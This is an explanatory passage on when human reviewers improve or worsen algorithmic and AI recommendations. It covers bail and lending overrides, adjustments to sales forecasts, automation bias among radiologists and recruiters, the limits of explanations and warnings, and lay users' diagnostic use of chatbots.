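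De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, tested more directly whether reviewers reject bad advice. They studied a child-protection hotline where a technical fault made the system show some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with other information about the family, which may be why they did better than the bail judges' results would suggest. In a later randomised trial, Grimon and Mills found that giving child-protection staff a risk tool reduced children's injuries. That trial compared staff with and without the tool, so it supports giving them the score but doesn't show that their overrides improved on the tool's recommendations.

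### Who gains and loses from overrides

Overrides can make decisions fairer or less fair than the algorithm's. In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues compared white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct and measured how much more often judges released the white defendants. About a third of judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm would have had. These tended to be the more accurate judges, who reduced the gap but did not eliminate it, so accuracy and fairness did not generally conflict in this city.

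Overrides can widen racial disparities. After hearing a violent case that had nothing to do with the defendants before them, judges became 10 percentage points less likely to release non-white defendants, while the fall for white defendants was under one point and not statistically significant. Angelova and colleagues suggest that judges more readily associated non-white defendants with the violent crime they had just heard about.

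Sentencing in Virginia shows a similar pattern. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and Doleac found judges departing from a risk tool's advice according to a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences, but Black defendants received longer ones. In Georgia, white parolees made up 43% of cases in which officers followed the algorithm and 35% of those in which they imposed closer supervision. Neither comparison proves bias, because judges and officers may have seen other relevant differences between the groups. But both show that an institution cannot assume a human reviewer will correct an algorithm's unfairness.

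Following the algorithm more often is not a reliable remedy either. The Wisconsin formula had a higher error rate than the judge for non-white defendants, so following it more often would probably have hurt them. An institution has to compare the gap between groups before and after overrides, among people with similar risk. Comparing raw release rates would mix unfair treatment with any real differences in risk.

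### Questions to ask before overriding

A reviewer usually can't know whether a particular override is right, but she can check whether it resembles those that helped.

1. **What do I know that the AI doesn't?** Lenders improved on the machine for customers who left no public trail. Judges who departed from the algorithm only in how they weighed its own inputs would have done slightly worse than it.
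2. **Does this fact really predict the outcome?** A missing telephone number worried the weaker judges although it says little about misconduct. If the organisation has records, the reviewer can look up how often people with the same feature default, reoffend or leave.
3. **Is it strong enough for this case?** A fact that doubles the odds of default should change the decision on the applicant rated at 12%, but not on one rated at 2%.
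4. **Do I dispute the risk, or how much risk to accept?** Lenders competing for customers gained sales by taking on worse credit risks. If the organisation wants that trade, it should change the threshold for every similar case instead of leaving it to whoever happens to review the file.
5. **Would I have decided this last week?** The weaker judges became harsher after an unrelated violent case and returned to normal within four shifts.
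6. **Would I do the same for someone from another group?** After the same kind of case, the fall in release rates was concentrated among non-white defendants.
7. **Is there a better response than simply reversing the recommendation?** The better judges more often released people with supervision or treatment, which can address a specific concern without detention.
8. **How have my earlier overrides turned out?** Judges' past results predicted their later ones, while their years of experience did not.

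## Adjusting a numerical forecast

A planner who changes a sales forecast can be partly right, by moving it in the right direction but too far, whereas an officer who overrides a recommendation to approve a loan is either right or wrong. Once the sales figures arrive, the company can compare both the model's forecast and the planner's with actual sales.

Suppose a model forecasts sales of 100 units. A manager knows of a promotion that the model leaves out, so she raises the forecast to 140. Sales are 125, so her change reduces the error from 25 to 15. If she had raised the forecast by half as much, to 120, the error would have been 5. She also raises the forecast for another product from 100 to 105, without any new information. Sales are 98, so this change increases the error from 2 to 7.

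An adjustment reduces the model's error if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the size of the error, so a more accurate model leaves less room for improvement. For the promoted product, any forecast between 100 and 150 would have beaten the model's. For the other product, only a forecast between 96 and 100 would have.

Planners call the improvement "forecast value added". *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a drug-sales forecasting system, defines it as the error before the adjustment minus the error after it. The manager's first change scores +10 and her second −5.

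### What planners' changes did at four companies

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. Software produced a sales forecast for each product, which planners could then adjust to allow for exceptional circumstances. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy in three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Lowering a forecast was much more likely to help than raising it.

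An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), breaks down the results for three manufacturers and a retailer. Errors are percentages of actual sales.

| Planners' change | Average error, before and after | Median error, before and after | Moved in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 29% → 40% | 20% → 18% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 47% → 27% | 21% → 16% | 28% |
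| Retailer, raised | 32% → 65% | 21% → 43% | 51% |
| Retailer, lowered | 41% → 29% | 25% → 21% | 21% |

When the manufacturers' planners raised forecasts, the median error fell but the average error rose, because a few of the increases made the forecasts far less accurate. A forecast that is too high can be off by several hundred per cent of actual sales, while one that is too low can't be off by more than 100%.

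At the manufacturers, increases below the median size went in the right direction only 55% of the time, compared with 74% for larger ones. At the retailer, the figures were 36% and 61%. Fildes and colleagues suggest that planners make large changes when they trust their information and small ones when they are hedging. They also cite laboratory studies which found that people adjust forecasts because they see patterns in random variation, as the manager may have done when she chose 105.

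Optimism explains much of the difference in accuracy between raising and lowering a forecast. After an increase, the final forecast was too high 66% of the time at the manufacturers and 83% at the retailer. Planners who lowered a forecast often cut it too little. This is also optimistic, but a cut that stops short of the actual figure always reduces the error.

Some of this optimism was deliberate. The pharmaceutical company preferred to forecast high, and the retailer's planners often entered the amount they wanted to stock instead of the amount they expected to sell. A shop that loses more from an empty shelf than from an unsold unit should hold extra stock, but it should account for those costs when deciding how much to stock, not when forecasting sales. Restocking systems are designed for unbiased forecasts, so padding a forecast raises costs and makes its accuracy impossible to assess.

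### Averaging the model and the manager

*Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (Blattberg and Hoch, 1990) examined a simple rule that gives equal weight to a model's forecast and a manager's. In five business forecasting situations, a combination of model and manager always did better than either alone. It raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts explain, by an average of 0.09 (16%) over the better of the two.

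Averaging the model's and the manager's forecasts works because their errors partly cancel. If the errors are independent, unbiased and typically the same size, averaging halves the average squared error. If a manager forecasts 140 without knowing that the model's forecast is 100, the two estimates are separate. Their average is 120, which is close to the actual value of 125.

If a planner starts from the model's forecast of 100 and adds 40, averaging her forecast with the model's simply halves her adjustment. That helps if she has added too much, but if sales turn out to be 160, it doubles her error from 20 to 40. Fildes and colleagues tested halving adjustments on data they had held back. For increases, it reduced the average error from 42.5% to 38.1% at the manufacturers and from 47.7% to 38.5% at the retailer, although the model's own forecasts were still more accurate. Planners' reductions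 had often been too small already, and halving them increased the average error in both groups.

A formula that used each company's records to set the weight on the planners' information did better. It cut the retailer's average error on increases to 27.4%, slightly below the model's 30.3%, and also improved on the planners' reductions. Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, likewise found that a method with trained weights was more accurate than ordinary adjustment or combining forecasts. However, Fildes and colleagues warn that if corrections are automatic, planners may put in less effort, or exaggerate their changes because they expect the system to shrink them.

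Fixed weights also don't account for whether the manager knows anything useful about a particular product. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), which found that people tend to apply a constant weight of their own accord. As a result, they stay too close to the algorithm's forecast when their private information is valuable and move too far from it when it isn't. Telling them which inputs the algorithm uses reduced the problem. For example, a manager who learns that the model leaves out promotions has a reason to adjust its forecasts only for products on promotion.

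### Why a little control can help

Even if many adjustments do harm, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, gives companies a reason to allow them. In three studies, participants who earned money for accuracy chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. This preference held even when the researchers severely restricted the changes participants could make.

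The benefit came from more people using the algorithm, so it is not evidence that their changes improved its forecasts. Small changes may be worth accepting if people would otherwise abandon the model after seeing it err, a problem known as algorithm aversion.

A strict limit on changes suits a planner who rarely has information the model doesn't use, but it is riskier for one with a promotion calendar. If the manager could change the model's forecast of 100 by only 10 units, she would enter 110. The actual figure was 125, so her error would be 15, the same as with her unrestricted forecast of 140. But if the promotion had gone as well as she expected, the limit would have left an error of 30 instead of none. At the four companies, large changes were the most likely to be useful.

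### When the measure is profit

A more accurate forecast isn't necessarily more profitable. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), by Kesavan and Kushwaha, tested how human changes to an algorithm's decisions affected profit at a car-parts retailer. The algorithm flagged poorly performing products to remove from the shelves, and the company's buyers rejected its choices more than half the time. The buyers were overriding a recommendation to remove a product, not adjusting a number.

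*In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (George Mason University, 2021) describes a 12-month trial, covering more than 30,000 products, in which a retailer followed its buyers' overrides of an algorithm in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. The stores that followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable. For products new to the market, however, the overrides raised profit by more than 23%, because the algorithm had no sales history for these products, while buyers could ask suppliers how a part was selling to dealerships. Most products were older, so the losses outweighed the gains.

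A later experiment at a car-parts chain had the opposite result overall. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants change the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm, and profit was 4.92% higher than with automation alone. One possible reason for the difference is that merchants supplied information about demand and left the algorithm to calculate the stock. Experiments by Flicker (2025), which the special issue also describes, support dividing the work this way. A method that corrected managers' forecasts for bias and then calculated the order did better than both the managers' own orders and the algorithmic benchmarks. But the two retail experiments also differ in other ways, so they cannot show that this division of work explains their different results.

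Changing a forecast adds variation of its own, so even a manager with good information can make it worse. For a single forecast, the effect on the squared error is:

adjustment² + 2 × adjustment × (original forecast − sales)

The manager's 40-unit increase adds 1,600 and removes 2,000, so the squared error falls from 625 to 225. A 60-unit increase for the same promotion would have added 3,600 and removed only 3,000, so the squared error would have risen. In their web appendix, Kesavan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to all the merchants' changes. The changes added about 2,360 to the variance of the forecast errors and removed about 4,130 by offsetting the algorithm's mistakes. Almost none of the improvement came from correcting a consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low, so a fixed correction could not have replaced the merchants.

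Merchants' adjustments helped mainly with new products and high earners. They reduced the average squared error by about 60% for new products but barely changed it for established ones. The fifth of products that had earned the most in the previous year accounted for 97% of the net gain in profit. Adjustments reduced profit on some low earners, yet merchants changed the forecasts for about four in five established products, whether they earned much or little.

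Adjustments raised profit more on products from large suppliers than on those from small ones, but the improvement in accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups. A company that measured only forecast errors would have missed the difference in profit.

### Whether the older patterns still hold

The four companies' software used simple statistical methods, often poorly tuned. At the retailer, repeating the last period's sales gave a more accurate forecast than the software did. Some planners were therefore correcting a bad model, and a good machine-learning system would leave them less to correct.

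Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and again found a difference between increases and reductions. Increases were more likely to make forecasts worse, while reductions, particularly large ones, usually helped. Overall, adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of products. They found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked. This seems to conflict with the car-parts result, but merchants there gained mainly on new and high-earning products, and an average across all of a company's products can hide such gains. The pooled study covers system forecasts in general, so it doesn't show whether the same pattern holds for machine-learning forecasts in particular.

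McKinley, Brau and Aloysius analysed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that replaced a traditional forecasting model with an AI system, and ran two laboratory experiments. The retailer's planners made larger adjustments to the AI's forecasts than to the traditional model's. In the laboratory, the AI label made no significant difference by itself, but in both settings people reacted more strongly to poor performance when the forecasts came from AI. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (2026), the team's summary, adds that planners made smaller adjustments as the algorithm improved. That is the right response, but the finding covers only how much planners changed the forecasts, not whether the changes helped.

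AI systems can now make the adjustments too. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes language-model agents that revise a statistical forecast and must support each revision with evidence. *JudgeCast* (2026), another automated adjuster, sometimes moves a forecast in the wrong direction or changes one that was already close, much as planners do. A company should score these changes the same way it scores a person's.

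### Reasons, small changes and scores

The planner should record her reason for changing a forecast before she changes it, preferably by choosing from a standard list that includes promotions, price changes and supply problems. Three of the four companies in the 2006 study had software with a notes facility, but planners used it so haphazardly that their notes could not help them explain their past adjustments. Good records would also give the manager the average effect of earlier promotions as a starting point for her next one. She would still have to stick to that average. *Information use in supply chain forecasting* describes experiments in which people who knew the average effect of a promotion let other information distract them from it.

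Limiting small adjustments is harder to justify on accuracy alone. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, based on a survey of 149 forecasters and four case studies, recommends limiting adjustments in general. But when Fildes and colleagues removed the smallest half of changes from their held-back data, the average error rose in three of the four groups in the table above and barely changed in the fourth. Small reductions had mostly been right, and large increases did the most damage. A sensible limit would therefore require a specific reason for any small increase, rather than ban all small changes. It would also save time, since the manufacturers' planners changed 61% to 92% of all forecasts.

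To score every change, the company has to keep the model's forecast as well as the adjusted and final ones. It can then calculate the value added for each reason, direction and size of change, and compare profits where possible. *Phorecaster365* warns against simply ranking reviewers, because some may handle harder products. Showing people their scores may not stop needless adjustments. Fildes and colleagues cite an experiment by Lim and O'Connor (1995) in which people kept making them even though a display showed they were costing them money. The company may have to change the forecasts itself. If the manager keeps adding 40 units for promotions that bring in 25, the company can enter 25 for the next one and ask her what makes this promotion different.

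## Noticing when a suggestion is wrong

A planner who changes a sales forecast learns how good the change was once the sales figures arrive. A radiologist who accepts an AI's wrong reading of a scan may never find out, so she has to notice the mistake while she is looking at the scan. Automation bias makes her less likely to notice it, because it leads her to check too little.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) demonstrated the problem with a simulated flight task. Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid, and others monitored the instruments without one. Those with the aid did worse, making errors of both omission and commission. They missed events that the aid failed to point out (omission), and they followed the aid when it contradicted both their training and instruments that were always right (commission). A radiologist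 makes an error of omission if she overlooks a tumour because the AI didn't mark it, and an error of commission if she reports a harmless blood vessel as dangerous because the AI did.

Several mechanisms can produce these errors. A reviewer who reads the suggestion first may interpret ambiguous evidence to fit it, which psychologists call anchoring. She may search less because she thinks she already has the answer. Her attention may lapse if errors are so rare that checking almost never finds one. She may also fail to learn from outcomes, partly because following the advice affects which outcomes she sees. The right remedy depends on the mechanism. A reviewer who barely looks at a scan may need more time with it, but extra time won't necessarily help one who looks carefully and still sees what the AI suggested.

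### The arithmetic of rare errors

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer corrects half of these errors, which removes 10, but she also wrongly changes 3% of the 980 correct answers, which adds about 29. After her review, there are about 39 errors instead of 20.

The same reviewer would be useful with a worse AI:

| AI's errors in 1,000 cases | Errors she corrects | Correct answers she spoils | Errors left |
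|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 29 | 39 |
| 100 | 50 | 27 | 77 |
| 200 | 100 | 24 | 124 |

The reviewer corrects as many errors as she introduces when the AI makes about 57 errors. If an organisation installs a better AI, review that used to help can therefore become harmful, even if the reviewers are as careful as before.

Her doubts are informative. She objects to 50% of wrong answers and 3% of correct ones, so she is about 17 times as likely to object when the AI is wrong. But the AI is right 49 times as often as it is wrong, so only about a quarter of her changes are corrections. To do better than the AI alone while still catching half of its errors, she would have to change fewer than about 1% of its correct answers.

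She could instead treat a doubt as a reason to check further. Suppose she passes the 39 answers she doubts to a colleague, who examines each one afresh and is right 90% of the time. The colleague fixes nine of the ten errors among them and spoils about three of the 29 correct answers. This leaves about 14 errors, including the ten she missed, down from the AI's 20, but it requires 39 more examinations.

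Without the colleague, her review is worthwhile only if the errors she removes are, on average, about three times as serious as those she adds. This may be true in cancer screening if she mostly catches missed tumours and mostly adds needless follow-up scans.

Because errors are rare, she also gets little practice at finding them. If she reviews 40 answers in a day, there is a 45% chance that none of them is wrong. Because she catches only half of the errors, she will notice about one error in every 100 answers.

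### What wrong advice does to experts

Experimenters make wrong advice much more common to measure its effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

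| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These figures don't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because the radiologists never rated mammograms without a suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy was about 60 points lower with wrong suggestions than with right ones, but that gap includes the help from right suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones.

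The table also shows under-reliance, as each group gave a different rating nearly a fifth of the time when the suggestion was right. At these rates, the inexperienced readers would get about 62% of the last 40 mammograms right and the very experienced readers about 71%, compared with 70% for the suggestions alone.

A smaller experiment isolates the effect of wrong advice by having the same people read the same scans with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans. The AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm in some scans. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at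 19 among very experienced ones.

The very experienced readers may have resisted because the AI marked a particular place that they could examine, whereas a BI-RADS rating is a matter of degree. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation, and nine readers are too few to show that wrong suggestions never sway experts.

People sometimes think critically about an AI's suggestion before changing their minds. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists gave their reasons for revising a first assessment. When they changed the rating, some said the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. An AI that agrees with a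 reviewer can therefore make her more certain without giving her any new evidence.

Wrong advice can follow a pattern when a model has learned to rely on something irrelevant. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested how 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states dealt with such a model. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and estimated the likelihood that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard AI model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one.

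The clinicians were 73.0% accurate alone. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. Because the loss was almost four times as large as the gain, the AI would improve accuracy overall only if fewer than about one patient in five received a biased prediction. A hospital would need to know how often its model is biased to tell whether it meets that condition.

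### Better AI and less effort

If reviewers check an AI's suggestions less when they trust it, a more accurate AI could lead to worse decisions. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua explains this with a model of a reviewer who examines a case only when the AI's chance of being wrong is high enough to justify the effort. Suppose her threshold is 10%. She will examine every case from an AI with a 15% chance of error and none from an AI with an 8% chance. If examination always revealed the truth, she would make no mistakes with the less accurate AI but would be wrong in 8 of every 100 cases with the more accurate one.

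Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each judged whether 44 job applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. He had the applicants' results from an international test of adult skills, so he could score every decision. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI or with one of three AI systems, and told them how accurate their system was. They received feedback on 12 practice applications, then judged the other 32 without feedback.

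| Accuracy of the AI | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application | How often they followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20 seconds | – |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 30 seconds | 53% |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Over 99% | 84.8% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters clearly spent less time on each application with the 85% system than with the 75% one. Dell'Acqua also concludes that they made worse decisions, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The one-point gap on the question of whether to interview could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). A ten-point score that also counted the recruiters' confidence gave a borderline result (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

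Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the 85% system would have done better by accepting all its recommendations. They made about 11 more wrong overrides than right ones per 100 applications. Recruiters with the 75% system worked harder and did about as well as the system alone. Even those who had read that their system was almost always right departed from its recommendations 15% of the time. The recruiters' main problem was therefore under-reliance, although people usually cite the experiment as a warning about over-reliance.

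The model assumes that a reviewer who makes an effort gets the answer right. But these recruiters were right only 72% of the time on their own, so more effort was unlikely to improve on a system that was right 85% of the time. Reduced effort is more dangerous where a careful reviewer can see what the AI has missed.

The instructions also said that one system had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". Collins notes that nobody can tell whether the recruiters reacted to the figures or to the wording. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

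### Errors that no single case reveals

A reviewer can check every case carefully and still miss a bias that is visible only across many cases. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people online to shortlist job applicants with the help of a simulated AI. For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two qualified candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the researchers had checked that these four were about equally well qualified. The fifth was unqualified and was included to test whether participants were paying attention.

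For high-status jobs, participants chose more White candidates than others 49% of the time when they had no AI. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only the White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the others. When a moderately biased AI favoured White candidates about 74% of the time, participants did so 75% of the time.

The candidates were equally good, so no individual choice here was a mistake. Someone who has to leave out one of four equal candidates might reasonably let the AI break the tie. The harm appears only when many choices are added up, and each participant saw just three shortlists with AI recommendations. Reviewers checking one shortlist at a time would probably miss this bias, so an employer would need to compare how often the AI recommends equally qualified people from different groups.

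Evidence from many cases doesn't help if the reviewer can't interpret it. In two experiments, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 223 physicians to decide whether to give an unproven drug to each of 60 imaginary patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision, the physicians immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

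In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whether or not they were labelled highly sensitive. Physicians treated 89% of the patients with that label and 56% of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

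Their own choices helped make the labels look right. The average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. At the true recovery rates, she would have seen about 19 recoveries in the first group and 14 in the second. She needed to compare treated with untreated patients within each group to discover that the drug worked equally well in both, but she had left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated. Following the labels also did harm, because about 13 patients in the second group went without the drug, and six or seven more of them would have recovered with it.

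In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct rating was zero. Vinas and colleagues suggest that when people often give a treatment and often see recoveries, they come to believe that the treatment causes the recoveries.

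The same researchers had found this pattern in 2025 among anonymous internet users, so medical training seems to have offered little protection. In the first experiment, physicians' opinions of AI in general and of this AI in particular had no detectable effect on how much they followed the labels. But the physicians had no other evidence, such as a medical history, and did not know whether anyone had validated the labels. In practice, doctors have more evidence that could contradict an AI, though they usually learn their patients' outcomes much later and less clearly.

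A hospital could make the comparison for its doctors by tabulating recoveries according to label and treatment. If doctors almost always follow the labels, the hospital may also need a trial to find out what happens when they don't.

### Explanations

A remedy for over-reliance must help reviewers reject wrong suggestions without making them reject too many right ones. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 AI answers, 20 of which are wrong. A remedy helps her catch 15 of the errors instead of 10, but also leads her to change 4% of the correct answers to wrong ones instead of 3%. She misses half as many errors, but the total number of wrong answers after her review rises from about 39 to 44. The remedy would still look successful in a study that measured only over-reliance.

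Developers often add explanations in the hope that people will notice when the AI's reasoning is poor. Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, using three datasets on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. The AI's recommendations improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong, which reduced under-reliance on the AI but increased over-reliance.

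Jabbour and colleagues gave half of their clinicians explanations that highlighted parts of the X-ray. With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations were 9.1 points less accurate than when working alone, compared with 11.3 points for those who did not. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a small additional loss to a recovery of more than half of the lost accuracy. Most of the loss remained even though, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed the model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

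Explanations add little even when the AI is working well. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's predictions and 88.5% when each prediction came with an explanation. The gain from adding explanations was not statistically significant. The same review reports a survey in which 97 clinicians rated explanations highly for clarity and trustworthiness, but such ratings don't show that anyone made better decisions.

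*In Search of Verifiability* accounts for much of this evidence by arguing that an explanation is useful if it lets a person verify the answer. A loan officer who reads that a model rejected an applicant because their income was $20,000 can check the file and find that the income is $200,000. A coloured patch on an X-ray shows which area influenced the model's answer, but the doctor still has to decide whether the shadow there is pneumonia. Explanations also take time to read, so they are most worthwhile when checking them is quicker than redoing the task.

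### Deciding first and other ways to force thought

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to make people think before they accepted an AI's advice. Some of their 199 participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

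Deciding first counters anchoring because the reviewer forms an opinion before she sees the AI's. But she has to assess every case in full, which takes time, and she may then cling to her answer, as the radiologists reading knee scans in Campagner and colleagues' data seem to have done.

When the AI is very accurate, deciding first can lead to more errors than always following its advice. Suppose a reviewer is right 90% of the time alone, the AI is right 98% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, only the AI is right in 98, only the reviewer is right in 18, and both are wrong in 2. If she decides first, then rejects 80% of wrong advice and adopts 34% of right advice when they disagree, the average rates that Berger and colleagues estimated, she will make about 70 errors. The AI alone would make 20. She might adopt more advice if she knew the AI was this accurate, but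 she would have to adopt much more to make as few errors as the AI.

Making people think harder about a suggestion does not always increase under-reliance this much. In Lu's field experiment, loan officers who were encouraged to question the AI's recommendations made more accurate decisions overall, so they must have avoided more errors than they added. Deciding first makes most sense when the reviewer is about as accurate as the AI or has evidence that it lacks. When the reviewer is much less accurate, an organisation could reserve the extra step for cases where a wrong answer would be especially harmful.

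### Showing uncertainty

If an AI gives a confidence score with each answer, reviewers can concentrate on the doubtful ones. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 answers have low scores, and these contain 15 of the 20 errors. The reviewer checks only those 100, as skilfully as before. She corrects seven or eight errors and spoils two or three correct answers, which leaves about 15 errors in total. About three-quarters of her changes are now corrections, compared with a quarter when she reviewed all 1,000.

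The reviewer misses the five errors among the confident answers, and the method fails if the confidence scores are poorly calibrated. A model that has learned to associate old age with pneumonia may give wrong answers with high confidence. Displaying the scores alone may also change little, as in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. The benefit in this example comes from the reviewer leaving the confident answers alone, which she may not do unless someone tells her to.

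### Training and warnings

General training teaches people that AI makes mistakes, but they also need to recognise those mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which all the physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Half of them then received a chatbot's diagnoses with deliberate errors in three of six cases. This design can test whether wrong advice misleads trained physicians, but measuring the effect of the training would require an untrained group.

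Practice on real cases may include too few AI errors to be useful. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases, there is about an 85% chance that eight practice cases will contain no errors. Trainers can add wrong suggestions deliberately, but reviewers may then think the AI errs more often than it does. This could cause the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues observed. Trainers who add errors should therefore tell reviewers how rare errors are in normal use.

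It is unclear whether training aimed at reviewers' own prejudices helps them notice the AI's. Some of Wilson and colleagues' participants took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before choosing candidates. They appeared to choose candidates who went against the stereotype about 13% more often, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant. Even if the effect is real, it might only shift people's choices without helping them detect the AI's bias.

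Warnings are easy to give, but the evidence that they work is poor. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' study were also influenced by recommendations they rated as poor. For high-status jobs, participants who rated the AI's quality lowest were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates when it recommended only non-White candidates.

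General warnings that change behaviour may lead people to reject good and bad advice alike. Dell'Acqua's recruiters followed the AI much less often when they had read that it was right 75% of the time instead of 85%, and their system was in fact less accurate. But their decisions were only about as accurate as the system's, so they would have done about as well by accepting every recommendation.

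A specific warning might work better. A doctor who reads "This model overestimates pneumonia in patients over 80" knows which predictions to doubt and in which direction, so she has no reason to distrust the model's advice about a patient of 50. The hospital can write such a warning only after it has found the fault, and should then also ask the developer to correct the model.

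## Using a chatbot's advice

A chatbot usually has only what the user types, whereas a hospital's model receives the X-ray and a bank's model receives the loan file. The user decides what to mention, reads an answer that may run to several paragraphs, chooses among the options in it, and can argue back. Errors can occur at each step. The user may leave out an important symptom, overlook the right diagnosis in a long answer, choose a wrong one, or argue until the chatbot changes a correct answer.

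### Where the public lost the diagnosis

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine being the patient in written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Participants named the conditions they considered and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. About 1,000 participants used one of three chatbots, and the other 300 used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

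When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group, without a chatbot, chose the right action about as often but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of chatbot users named one, those odds would mean that about 47% of the control group did.

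The conversations show where the relevant conditions went missing.

| Cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned during the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
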